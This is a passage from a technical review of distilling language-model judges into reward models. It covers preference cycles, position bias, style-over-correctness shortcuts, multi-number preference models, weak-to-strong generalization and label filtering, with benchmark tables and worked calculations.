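Results vary widely between inputs, which the averages don't show. In Gupta and Kumar's coherence test, each judge produced at least one cycle on a third to a half of the documents. On the worst document, Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples. Coin tosses would average 14, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20. The formula can also be loose. When a document has a single cycle, the scores must disagree with the judge on one of the 28 pairs, or 3.6%, but c/3 is only 0.6%.

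Cycles were more common when answers were close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate, 8.5%, was for three chatbots of similar ability. When Xu and colleagues averaged its verdicts over all instructions to compare 20 chatbots, no cycles remained among the chatbots.

### Presentation order

A reward model's scores don't depend on presentation order. If the judge's verdict follows position on a share p of pairs, the reward model's agreement with verdicts taken in a random order therefore averages at most 1 − p/2. Lee and colleagues measured p for three sizes of PaLM 2 on summaries:

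| Judge | Verdict follows position | Position usually favored | Ceiling on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First | 91% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second | 89.5% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second | 72% |

Randomizing the order of the summaries turns position bias into noise, but a fixed order can teach the reward model a false preference. When position decided PaLM 2 XS's choice, it chose the second summary 99% of the time. Suppose two models write equally good summaries and one model's summaries always come second. That model would win about 77% of the comparisons (55% through position and half of the 44% that position doesn't decide). A reward model trained on these labels could learn to prefer that model's style.

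Averaging over both answer orders removes this source of disagreement, but it can't create a preference where the judge has none. Xu's group found that using both orders instead of a random one reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging left many of its preferences near 0.5, where tiny differences decide the winner.

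### Comparing two answers

A judge that reads both answers can focus on their differences. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that pairwise verdicts tend to be more stable and closer to human judgments than separate ratings.

Suppose two answers make 20 factual claims each and differ in only one, which is true in the first and false in the second. Suppose also that the judge and the reward model each assess a claim correctly 95% of the time. A judge that checks only the claim that differs picks the better answer 95% of the time, counting a tie as half a correct choice. A reward model that counts the true claims in each answer, making independent errors, picks it only 74% of the time, because mistakes about the 19 shared claims often outweigh the one real difference.

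If the reward model makes the same mistakes about the shared claims in both answers, those mistakes cancel and it also reaches 95%. Real reward models presumably fall in between. A single score can never represent a cycle of preferences, but reading the answers separately is only a practical difficulty, since a reward model that assessed every claim perfectly would lose nothing by it. Losing the judge's written reasoning is also a practical difficulty, and some training methods partly recover that reasoning.

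### The judge's criteria

Developers can change a judge's criteria by editing its prompt, but an ordinary reward model has no such prompt. To test how two labelling prompts affected the final policy, Lee's group had to train a separate reward model on each prompt's labels. If two judging prompts produce different verdicts on 20% of pairs, a reward model that perfectly copies the judge under one prompt agrees with the judge under the other on only 80% of pairs. No single set of scores can average more than 90% agreement across the two prompts.

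A similar limit applies when the criteria vary at random within the training set, as they did in *Constitutional AI*. If 12 of its 16 principles favor the first answer in a pair, a reward model can match the verdict from a randomly drawn principle at most 75% of the time, by preferring that answer.

Criteria that depend only on the user's question are easier for a reward model to learn. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge a checklist that another language model had written for each question. A reward model could in principle infer such a checklist from the question, but it couldn't apply a new checklist for the same question unless the developer added that checklist to its input.

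Combining several criteria can also create cycles. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer wins on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but the combined verdicts form a cycle.

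### Models that output more than one number

One alternative is to train a student that compares two answers directly and predicts the winner. It can reproduce cycles, but ranking 16 answers takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores. Its predictions can also depend on the order of the answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that shuffling the answers during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

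Their own alternative, the General Preference Model, reads each answer separately but gives it a list of numbers (an embedding) instead of one score. In the simplest version, answer A gets two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and answer B gets b₁ and b₂. The preference for A over B is

s = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and σ(s) is the probability that A wins. If the second number is always 1, s becomes a₁ − b₁ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If instead each pair of numbers marks a point on a circle of radius 1, s is the sine of the angle from A to B. Put A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with s = 0.87. Larger versions use several such circles and weight them according to the question.

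Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on four small datasets of cycles. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The General Preference Model scored 100% on all four datasets, while an ordinary reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can't exceed 66.7% when every triple is cyclic, so three of the ordinary model's four results were close to the maximum, although the researchers compare it to random guessing. The test also reused the training examples with different pairs, so it is better evidence that the General Preference Model can represent cycles than that it can predict new ones.

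The benefit on ordinary data is less clear. On RewardBench, the best version of the model raised the score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Cycles can't explain these gains, because each RewardBench pair simply contrasts a better answer with a worse one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, made a similar comparison on the harder RewardBench 2, and the advantage nearly vanished:

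| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model (2 or 4 numbers) | Score plus embedding (2 or 4 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 55.3 or 56.4 | 57.6 or 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 or 69.7 | 71.0 or 70.7 |

The last column is their own model, which adds an ordinary score difference to the embedding term so that it can represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. A single circle can't represent this, because the answers that the best one beats would all have to lie within the same half of the circle, where they can't form a cycle. The added score can place the best answer above the rest. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the combined version led Bradley–Terry by at most 0.85 points, which is within sampling error.

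Results from training policies are also mixed. In one of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot test judged by GPT-4-Turbo, from 40.9% to 41.6%. But the policy's answers also became longer, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 42.6% to 39.5%. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% using an ordinary reward model. Its method also rescales each part of the embedding separately and adjusts the weights during training, so the gain can't be credited to the richer preference model alone.

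### Are the cycles worth keeping?

If a judge's cycles are mostly mistakes, a reward model that fails to reproduce them loses agreement but not accuracy. Suppose the judge has a consistent ranking in mind but reverses each verdict independently with probability e. The chance that three answers form a cycle is then

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Even if GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained no real cycles, an error rate of 9.3% would be enough to produce its highest rate of cycles, 8.5%. A reward model that recovered the underlying ranking would then agree with only 90.7% of the judge's verdicts, and every disagreement would correct a mistake by the judge.

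Some developers treat cycles this way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes its single score as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. Its developers corrected or gave less weight to labels that formed cycles contradicting a reward model aligned with human judgments. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) likewise assumes that cycles come mainly from random error, but acknowledges that answers with different strengths can produce real ones.

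Gupta and Kumar tested the idea by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Compared with a simple ranking by win rate, the resulting ranking agreed with human raters on one more pair of summarization systems for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two. They conclude that the cycles are "sparse noise". With only eight systems to rank, however, the test was unlikely to detect a difference.

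Random error doesn't explain every cycle. GPT-4-Turbo produced some on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its three verdicts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found frequent cycles in Qwen3-14B's preferences when they compared enough answers per question, even after averaging over both orders and five queries. Asking about one checklist item at a time made cycles less common but didn't eliminate them, so combining criteria was only part of the cause.

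Studies of language models' own preferences also suggest that some cycles are systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model can switch between several consistent rankings, and that pooling choices made under different rankings produces cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models' moral choices against three statistical models that allow for random variation, and often found that no single ranking could explain the choices. Neither result shows how many cycles are systematic when a judge compares the quality of answers.

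Even a systematic cycle matters less if it involves only weak answers. When one answer beats all the others, a single score can still put it first, however inconsistent the judge is about the rest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore also counted the questions on which no answer beat all the others.

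## On which inputs does the reward model depart from its judge?

An ordinary distilled reward model loses most of its accuracy on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The worse answer may be longer, more polished or more heavily formatted, but it contains an error or answers a different question. When the better answer also looks better, the reward model can match or outscore its judge.

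The clearest figures come from the *RM-Distiller* experiments, in which Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 10,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

| Subset | GPT-4o | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 96.1 | 93.3 | −2.8 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 70.7 | 37.7 | −33.0 |
| RewardBench, safety | 87.8 | 69.3 | −18.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 75.1 | 81.0 | +5.9 |
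| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 83.8 | 91.9 | +8.1 |
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 70.9 | 62.3 | −8.6 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 48.2 | 13.6 | −34.6 |

Hard chat accounts for about two-thirds of the 12-point gap on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, the hard pairs account for nearly all of the gap, because the student's lead on easy pairs roughly cancels its deficit on normal ones. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the student's deficits were 25.8 points on hard chat and 32.3 on the hard RM-Bench pairs. The deficit on safety may have a different cause, since the correct choice in many of those pairs depends on whether to refuse a request.

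### Style against correctness

The student scores 91.9% on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the more elaborate answer is correct, and 13.6% on its hard pairs, where the more elaborate answer is wrong. These scores are close to the 100% and 0% that a model would get by always choosing the more elaborate answer. A student that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50% on both.

Subtracting the hard score from 100 gives the share of hard pairs on which a model picked the elaborate, wrong answer. (For the prompted models, this assumes that they rarely gave both answers equal scores.)

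| Model | Picks the elaborate answer when it is correct | Picks the elaborate answer when it is wrong | Picks the correct answer when styles match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the judge | 83.8% | 51.8% | 70.9% |
| Student before training | 69.6% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| Student after 1,000 instructions | 86.2% | 89.7% | 47.8% |
| Student after 10,000 instructions | 91.9% | 86.4% | 62.3% |

GPT-4o also leans towards elaborate answers, but it is 32 points less likely to choose one that contains an error. For the fully trained student, the difference is only 5.5 points. The student had learned something about correctness, since it scored 62.3% when the styles matched, but when they differed, style nearly always decided its choice.

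The student also learned to prefer elaborate answers before it learned to judge pairs with matching styles. After 1,000 instructions, it picked the elaborate answer in nearly nine out of ten pairs with different styles, but its accuracy was no better than chance when the styles matched. Training on the other 9,000 instructions raised its accuracy on matched pairs by 14.5 points and left its preference for elaborate answers almost unchanged. The student trained on Qwen3-14B's labels showed the same pattern.

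Training on GPT-4o's labels lowered the student's score on EvalBiasBench, the small test of common judging biases, from 44.4% to 30.0%. GPT-4o itself scored 70.0%. On the pairs that test for a preference for length, the trained student got 1 of 17 right and GPT-4o scored 44.1%, both below chance.

The 80 pairs are divided among six biases, so the results for any one bias are unreliable. In one group of 13 pairs, the prompt refers to a text the user hasn't supplied, and the worse answer typically invents its content. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels got one of these pairs right, while the student trained on Qwen3-14B's labels got all 13 right.

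### Fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar tests

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in four small judges that other groups had trained on large sets of verdicts. These judges write their verdicts as text, so they aren't reward models in the strict sense. Huang and colleagues tested them on LLMBar, whose adversarial pairs contain one answer that follows the instruction and a more fluent or longer one that doesn't. The 319 adversarial pairs in RewardBench's hard chat section come from LLMBar.

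| Judge | Source of its training labels | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 28.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | GPT-4 | 53.0% | 23.2% |
| PandaLM 7B | GPT-3.5 | 59.0% | 23.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | Listed as human | 70.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4, prompted | None | 93.5% | 71.2% |

The last column is the average over the four adversarial subsets, weighted by size. All four fine-tuned judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored well above it. Prometheus grades each answer separately, so ties between answers may have lowered its scores somewhat.

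Models trained on labels from each of the three sources failed in much the same way, which suggests that GPT-4's verdicts in particular aren't the cause. Huang and colleagues propose that a model trained to write fluent, wordy text may also come to prefer it when judging. In support, they report that DeBERTa, which doesn't generate text, was less biased. But DeBERTa still got only 36.7% of the adversarial pairs right, so this can't be the whole explanation.

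The fine-tuned judges also fell behind GPT-4 on tests that have little to do with style:

| Test | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversations | 66.9% | 48.7–55.2% |
| Factual errors in answers to questions | 72.5% | 47.9–58.3% |
| Factual errors in summaries | 72.0% | 44.5–53.1% |
| Factual errors in dialogue | 84.5% | 51.0–63.1% |
| Toxic messages | 94.5% | 77.1–87.4% |
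| Choosing the safer of two answers | 98.8% | 57.0–86.9% |

Only the multi-turn test includes all four judges. The factuality and toxicity rows cover Auto-J and Prometheus, and the safety row covers the other three. Part of the loss comes from the unfamiliar format. Auto-J and Prometheus were trained to grade answers on a scale, so the researchers had to convert their grades to yes or no by searching for the best cut-off.

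Changing the instructions seldom helped the fine-tuned judges. Auto-J and Prometheus scored slightly lower when the prompt asked specifically about factual errors than with their original prompts. When asked to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their old output format and wrote no reasoning. The same request raised the scores of GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned as a judge, by 2.7 and 5.6 points on two test sets. The one clear exception among the fine-tuned judges was Auto-J, whose score on the safety pairs rose from 71.8% to 86.9% with a prompt about safety. A standard reward model has no prompt, so it would not get even this occasional benefit.

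The students also depart from their judge in similar ways. On the JudgeLM test set, the Vicuna and DeBERTa students trained on the same GPT-4 labels agreed with one another (F1 scores of about 83 to 85) more than with the later GPT-4 or the test labels (68 to 72 for the labels). If the students' errors were random and independent, two students would match each other less often than they matched the labels, so most of their errors must be shared. Because the models differ in size and architecture, the most likely common source is the training set.

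### A specialised domain

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, with preferences that law students had verified. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as a judge, scored 86.9%. The best standard reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3, scored 78.1%, about level with much larger prompted models such as DeepSeek-R1. The same-sized version built on Llama 3.1 scored 70.9%, so the base model's knowledge probably matters a good deal here.

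The researchers also distilled a legal judge of their own. For each question, they sampled six answers from two models and had GPT-5.2 score each answer against a reference solution. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. A reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on about 39,000 such pairs scored 73.0% on the benchmark, compared with 88.7% for GPT-5.2 with reference solutions and 80.5% without them.

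Much of that 15.8-point gap comes from the reference solution, which the reward model never receives. Compared with GPT-5.2 working without references, the student's deficit depends on the task:

| Legal skill | GPT-5.2, no reference | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding outcomes, such as sentence lengths | 78.9% | 77.0% | −1.9 |
| Recalling the law | 84.2% | 78.4% | −5.7 |
| Extracting information from documents | 75.4% | 64.9% | −10.5 |
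| Analysing facts and evidence | 83.0% | 72.4% | −10.6 |
| Drafting legal documents | 77.4% | 66.1% | −11.3 |

The questions in the bottom three rows are on average more than twice as long as those in the top two. Checking an answer against a long case file may be particularly hard for a model that has to score it in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. The drafting section has only 124 pairs, though, and the benchmark wasn't designed to isolate the effect of length. Style may also play a part, because a student that favoured longer answers would do well on the outcome tasks, where the preferred answers are nearly twice as long as the rejected ones.

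Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% when prompted to compare the two answers. The reward model trained from it scored 73.0%, so distillation didn't help this student. A second student, based on Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 65.8% when prompted to 72.6% after training on the same pairs. The two base models started ten points apart and the reward models finished within half a point of each other, which again suggests that the training set affected the final scores more than the base model did.

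### Newer reward models

A model that gives each answer one score doesn't have to rely on style. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges and reward models on a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They had a language model rewrite the answers in pairs that people had labelled. To test for a preference for confident language, for example, the model made the worse answer more assertive and the better answer less so, while keeping the content as close to the original as possible. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The researchers measured how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

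Both 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models reversed 11.4% of their correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 10.2%, but its figure includes three biases that don't apply to reward models, such as position bias. On the other nine biases, it reversed about 8.5%. The other five reward models, all about the same size, reversed between 20.6% and 26.6%.

Specific-sounding details misled the Skywork models more often than Claude, reversing nearly 8% of the Skywork models' verdicts and 1.7% of Claude's. The Skywork models were also more sensitive to statements of gender or race at the start of the better answer, but this result is hard to interpret because opening with "I am a woman" for no reason arguably makes an answer slightly worse. The remaining difference between Claude and the Skywork models doesn't come mainly from length or formatting. More attractive formatting reversed about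 a fifth of the verdicts for all three models, and greater length reversed between 11% and 16%.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these weaknesses. Another reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as the Llama-based Skywork model on the original pairs (83.1% and 83.0%) but reversed twice as many verdicts (23.3%). The researchers attribute the difference to Skywork's larger and cleaner training set. That set combines human guidance with several language-model judges, so Skywork's result shows what a reward model of this size can achieve, but not what it would learn from one judge's labels.

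### Do the labels teach the shortcut?

A student could learn to rely on style in two ways. The judge might favour stylish answers and pass that preference on through its labels. Or the labels might be mostly right, but the better answer in the training pairs might usually also be the more stylish one, so nothing in the data penalises a student for relying on style.

Language-model judges have some preferences that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add a single feature, such as flattery or jargon. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the more flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. A reward model trained on these judges' labels could learn to reward flattery even if the answer pairs were well chosen. It could likewise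 learn GPT-4o's preference for elaborate answers, which appeared on RM-Bench.

But GPT-4o's preference for elaborate answers is much weaker than its student's. Averaged over RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs, GPT-4o and the untrained student each picked the elaborate answer 68% of the time, while the trained student picked it 89% of the time, so something in training strengthened the preference.

Correct labels alone could do this if the student is poor at judging content. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer used list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. Suppose a student learns from pairs with that tilt, and that its own check of the content is right 62% of the time, as on RM-Bench's matched pairs. When style points to one answer and the content check to the other, the stylish answer is the better one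 in

0.655 × 0.38 / (0.655 × 0.38 + 0.345 × 0.62) ≈ 54%

of cases, assuming that the two cues are independent. The student makes fewer errors by following style. A model whose content check is right 71% of the time, like GPT-4o's on the same pairs, should follow the content instead, because the stylish answer is then better in only 44% of these conflicts. The figures come from different datasets, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a judge and a student could treat the same evidence differently without any error in the labels.

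A single feature may be too weak a cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) estimates that always preferring the longer answer would reproduce only 57.1% of the human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset. But several such features often occur together, and a reward model can combine them.

The best test of the two explanations would keep the judge fixed and change the pairs. Zhou and colleagues came close to this when they trained students with GPT-4o's scores on two sets of pairs. One set contained the answers sampled from small models, and the other came from Skywork's curated preference dataset, which includes pairs that researchers had built to counter judging biases. The training loss was the same, a version of Bradley–Terry that pushes the students' scores further apart when GPT-4o's ratings are further apart.

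| Test | Sampled pairs | Curated pairs | GPT-4o itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, hard chat | 33.6% | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 17.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 90.4% | 80.3% | 83.8% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 80.8% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

With the curated pairs, the student matched GPT-4o on both subsets where the ordinary student had failed. It picked the elaborate answer in 66% of RM-Bench pairs with different styles, about as often as GPT-4o did. It also lost ten points on easy pairs, as expected of a model that had stopped relying on style. The 13-point fall in reasoning is a real loss, and a preference for style may not explain all of it. Using Qwen3-14B's scores instead of GPT-4o's gave similar gains on the two hard subsets.

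Curation also changed the labels, because it kept only pairs on which GPT-4o agreed with the dataset's existing label, which removed many of GPT-4o's mistakes. A student trained on curated pairs with the dataset's labels and no scores from GPT-4o did about as well on hard chat (71.3%) and somewhat worse on the hard RM-Bench pairs (43.2%). Most of the improvement therefore came from the curated data rather than GPT-4o's scores, but the experiment can't separate the effect of better pairs from that of cleaner labels.

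Other evidence also points to the training pairs. In *Codifying the Judge*, students scored below chance on hard chat whether GPT-4 or simple programs had labelled their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the pairs directly, adding some in which the worse answer had the misleading feature. Their reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vague answers and jargon, but rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, which the original models had not favoured more than people did.

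The training pairs therefore seem to be the main cause of the shortcut, with the judge's preferences adding to it. Well-chosen pairs can help only if the judge labels them correctly. GPT-4o was right on 48.2% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, so if a developer used it to label similar pairs and didn't check the results, about half of the labels would favour the elaborate, wrong answer.

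## Can the reward model become more accurate than its judge?

A reward model can outscore the judge that labelled its training data. Training on many pairs averages out the judge's random mistakes, but the reward model learns systematic mistakes as though they were correct. Fixing those takes information from another source, such as human labels, checkable answers or knowledge the reward model already has. The best-known reward model to outscore its own judges, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, had a lot of human help.

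### Random errors average out

Suppose the judge's underlying preference favours the first answer with probability p, and a random error then flips the label with probability η. The label favours the first answer with probability

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = (1 − 2η)p + η

With η = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.56. Subtracting one half from the formula gives (1 − 2η)(p − ½), which has the same sign as p − ½ whenever η is below one half. The flips therefore shrink the margin without changing which answer the labels favour on average, and stronger preferences stay stronger. For p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the Bradley–Terry score difference that fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

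If the judge's underlying preference is right on 90% of pairs and 20% of its labels then flip, the labels are right on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. A reward model that learned the underlying preference perfectly would be right on 90%, 16 points more than the labels it was trained on. The flips would increase the number of pairs it needed, but no amount of data would correct the remaining 10%, where the underlying preference is wrong.

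A judge's errors act as random noise if nothing the reward model can detect in the answers predicts them, even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair. The training data rarely includes many labels for the same pair, so the reward model has to average over similar pairs. If the judge errs mostly when the worse answer is longer, its errors on similar pairs mostly favour the longer answer, and averaging preserves them.

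*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for regression, where models predict a number. Measured against the truth, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the "misfit", which is the student's error measured against the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof assumes that the student could represent the truth exactly, which is doubtful for a small reward model. When the task is to choose between two answers, the student can gain as much as the misfit only if it is right every time it disagrees with the judge. In *How2Everything*, the student disagreed with GPT-5 on 19 procedures and was right on only 7.

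### Reversals in summarisation

In two of the three comparisons that Lee and colleagues report for summaries, the reward model scored higher than the labels it learned from.

| Judge and prompt | Labels matching human raters | Reward model matching human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | +3.7 |
| PaLM 2 L, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | +1.8 |
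| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | −3.8 |

The two columns come from different samples, and the reward models' sample was probably harder. If so, the first two gains are larger than they appear.

Averaging should help most in the first row. PaLM 2 XS is both judge and student there, so the student has no advantage in size, and the judge's choice followed the position of the summaries on 56% of pairs. If averaging over both orders left those labels no better than chance, the labels on the other 44% would have to be right about 79% of the time to give an overall accuracy of 62.7%. A student could learn from the informative labels and apply what it learned to every pair.

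The student had another source of knowledge, because it started from a copy of PaLM 2 XS that the researchers had already trained to write Reddit summaries. When the labels came from PaLM 2 L, starting from that copy instead of the ordinary PaLM 2 XS raised accuracy by 1.2 points, so the earlier training may account for part of the 3.7-point gain.

The labels in the third row were better than those in the second but trained a worse reward model, and the reason for this is less clear. One possible reason is that a judge that has just argued for one summary gives probabilities near 0 or 1, as Bai's group found, so its mistakes carry full weight in training. A judge that answers directly may be less confident when it is wrong. Lee's group didn't test this, but they did try sampling several written explanations per pair and averaging the resulting preferences, which made the labels agree less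 with human raters. Averaging should have helped if the judge's errors came mainly from chance variation in its reasoning.

### Systematic errors are copied

A project outside reward modelling shows the difference between the two kinds of error clearly. For *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) needed 30 million written descriptions, each covering one player's style in one chess game. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, wrote about 3 million of them from the moves and a card of facts measured from the board. Badanin then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on these descriptions.

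To measure agreement, Badanin had another language model extract the claims in each description. Badanin then computed Cohen's kappa between the student's and teacher's claims about the same game and subtracted the kappa for different games. The score is this difference divided by the same difference for two samples from the teacher, so 100% means the student matches the teacher as well as the teacher matches itself. The student scored 106%. It always wrote its most likely description, which left out the random variation between the teacher's samples.

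The student's descriptions were about as truthful as its teacher's. A simple program checked them for five kinds of false claim, such as a sacrifice that never happened or a queen trade in a game where the queens stayed on the board. It found such claims in 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions and 4.5% of the student's. A second teacher, Apertus-v1.5-70B, made them in 18.2% of its descriptions, most often by inventing sacrifices. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' descriptions made them in 14% to 19% of their own.

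Early work on learning from a less capable teacher found the same problem in reward models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small OpenAI models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels. This reverses the usual arrangement in distillation, since the student is more capable than its teacher. They measured how much of the performance gap the student closed between its teacher and the same large model trained on correct labels.

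Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every setting. But on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually closed about 10% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%. For example, with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 70%, closing 10% of the gap would put the student at 61%. On ordinary language tasks such as sentiment analysis, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap.

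Burns and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to students imitating their supervisors' mistakes. The students often agreed with their supervisors on a larger share of test items than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of pairs and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of all pairs.

When the student reward model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. If the errors in the labels were random noise, more training would be expected to have the opposite effect. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor completely.

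Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This is discouraging for ordinary distillation, where the student is smaller than its supervisor and has less knowledge of its own to counter a wrong label.

A student that beats its teacher on the dataset it was trained on may not do so on other datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One student outscored its teacher by 1.48 points on held-out pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, but by only 0.52 on RAIL, another dataset about harmful answers. A second student, trained with an extra term that encouraged confident predictions, covered 1,537.5% of the distance from its teacher to the ceiling on its own dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, but scored 0.39 points below its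 teacher on Anthropic's. The percentage is that large only because the teacher was already almost level with the ceiling, so it is a poor measure of the size of the gain.

### Filtering labels with a second signal

A second source of labels can expose the judge's systematic errors if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and the second source is wrong on 30%, with independent errors. They agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs, and both are wrong on 6%. If the developer keeps only the pairs where the two agree, the error rate falls from 20% to 6/62, or 9.7%, even though the second source is less accurate than the judge. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit shrinks and can disappear.

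Badanin used the program that had found the false claims to filter the training data, keeping only the 80% of games for which none of the teacher's five descriptions failed the check. After retraining on these games, the student made such claims in 0.5% of its descriptions, about a ninth of the teacher's rate. However, the same program did the filtering and the scoring, and it covers only five kinds of claim. Badanin also applied it to the second teacher's descriptions and added those that passed to the first teacher's. The student trained on this combined set was no better grounded in the facts of the game. Other kinds of invented events had passed the check.

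Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a broader check on their judge's labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the whole answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked each step of solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. A second model, specialised in mathematics, continued the solution eight times from each step, and the researchers counted the step as wrong if none of the eight attempts reached the known final answer. They kept a solution only if both methods located the error at the same step.

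The two methods fail for different reasons. The judge can overlook a mistake in a plausible argument. The continuations can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer, or fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is hard.

On ProcessBench, a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the benchmark's four sets of problems. F1 combines the two abilities and is low if either is weak.

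| Model | Finds the first error | Recognises a correct solution | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge | 46.1% | 93.4% | 61.2 |
| 7B student, judge's labels | 31.1% | 96.6% | 46.5 |
| 7B student, labels from continuations | 30.6% | 64.7% | 40.1 |
| 7B student, filtered labels | 62.7% | 88.8% | 73.5 |

The judge missed more than half of the errors, and the student trained on the judge's labels alone missed even more. The student trained on filtered labels found twice as many errors as the first student. It also scored 12.3 points higher than the judge, with about a tenth as many parameters as the judge.

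Filtering doesn't account for all of the improvement. The students in the second and third rows learned from 860,000 solutions. Filtering that set left about 40% of it, and a student trained on the remainder did about as well as the one trained on all of the judge's labels. The much higher score in the last row came after the researchers also enlarged the dataset. In a related experiment, filtering reduced 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues don't report a student trained on the judge's labels alone at that scale, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from more data. The method also needs problems with known answers, which rules out most of what people ask a chatbot.

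### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its judges

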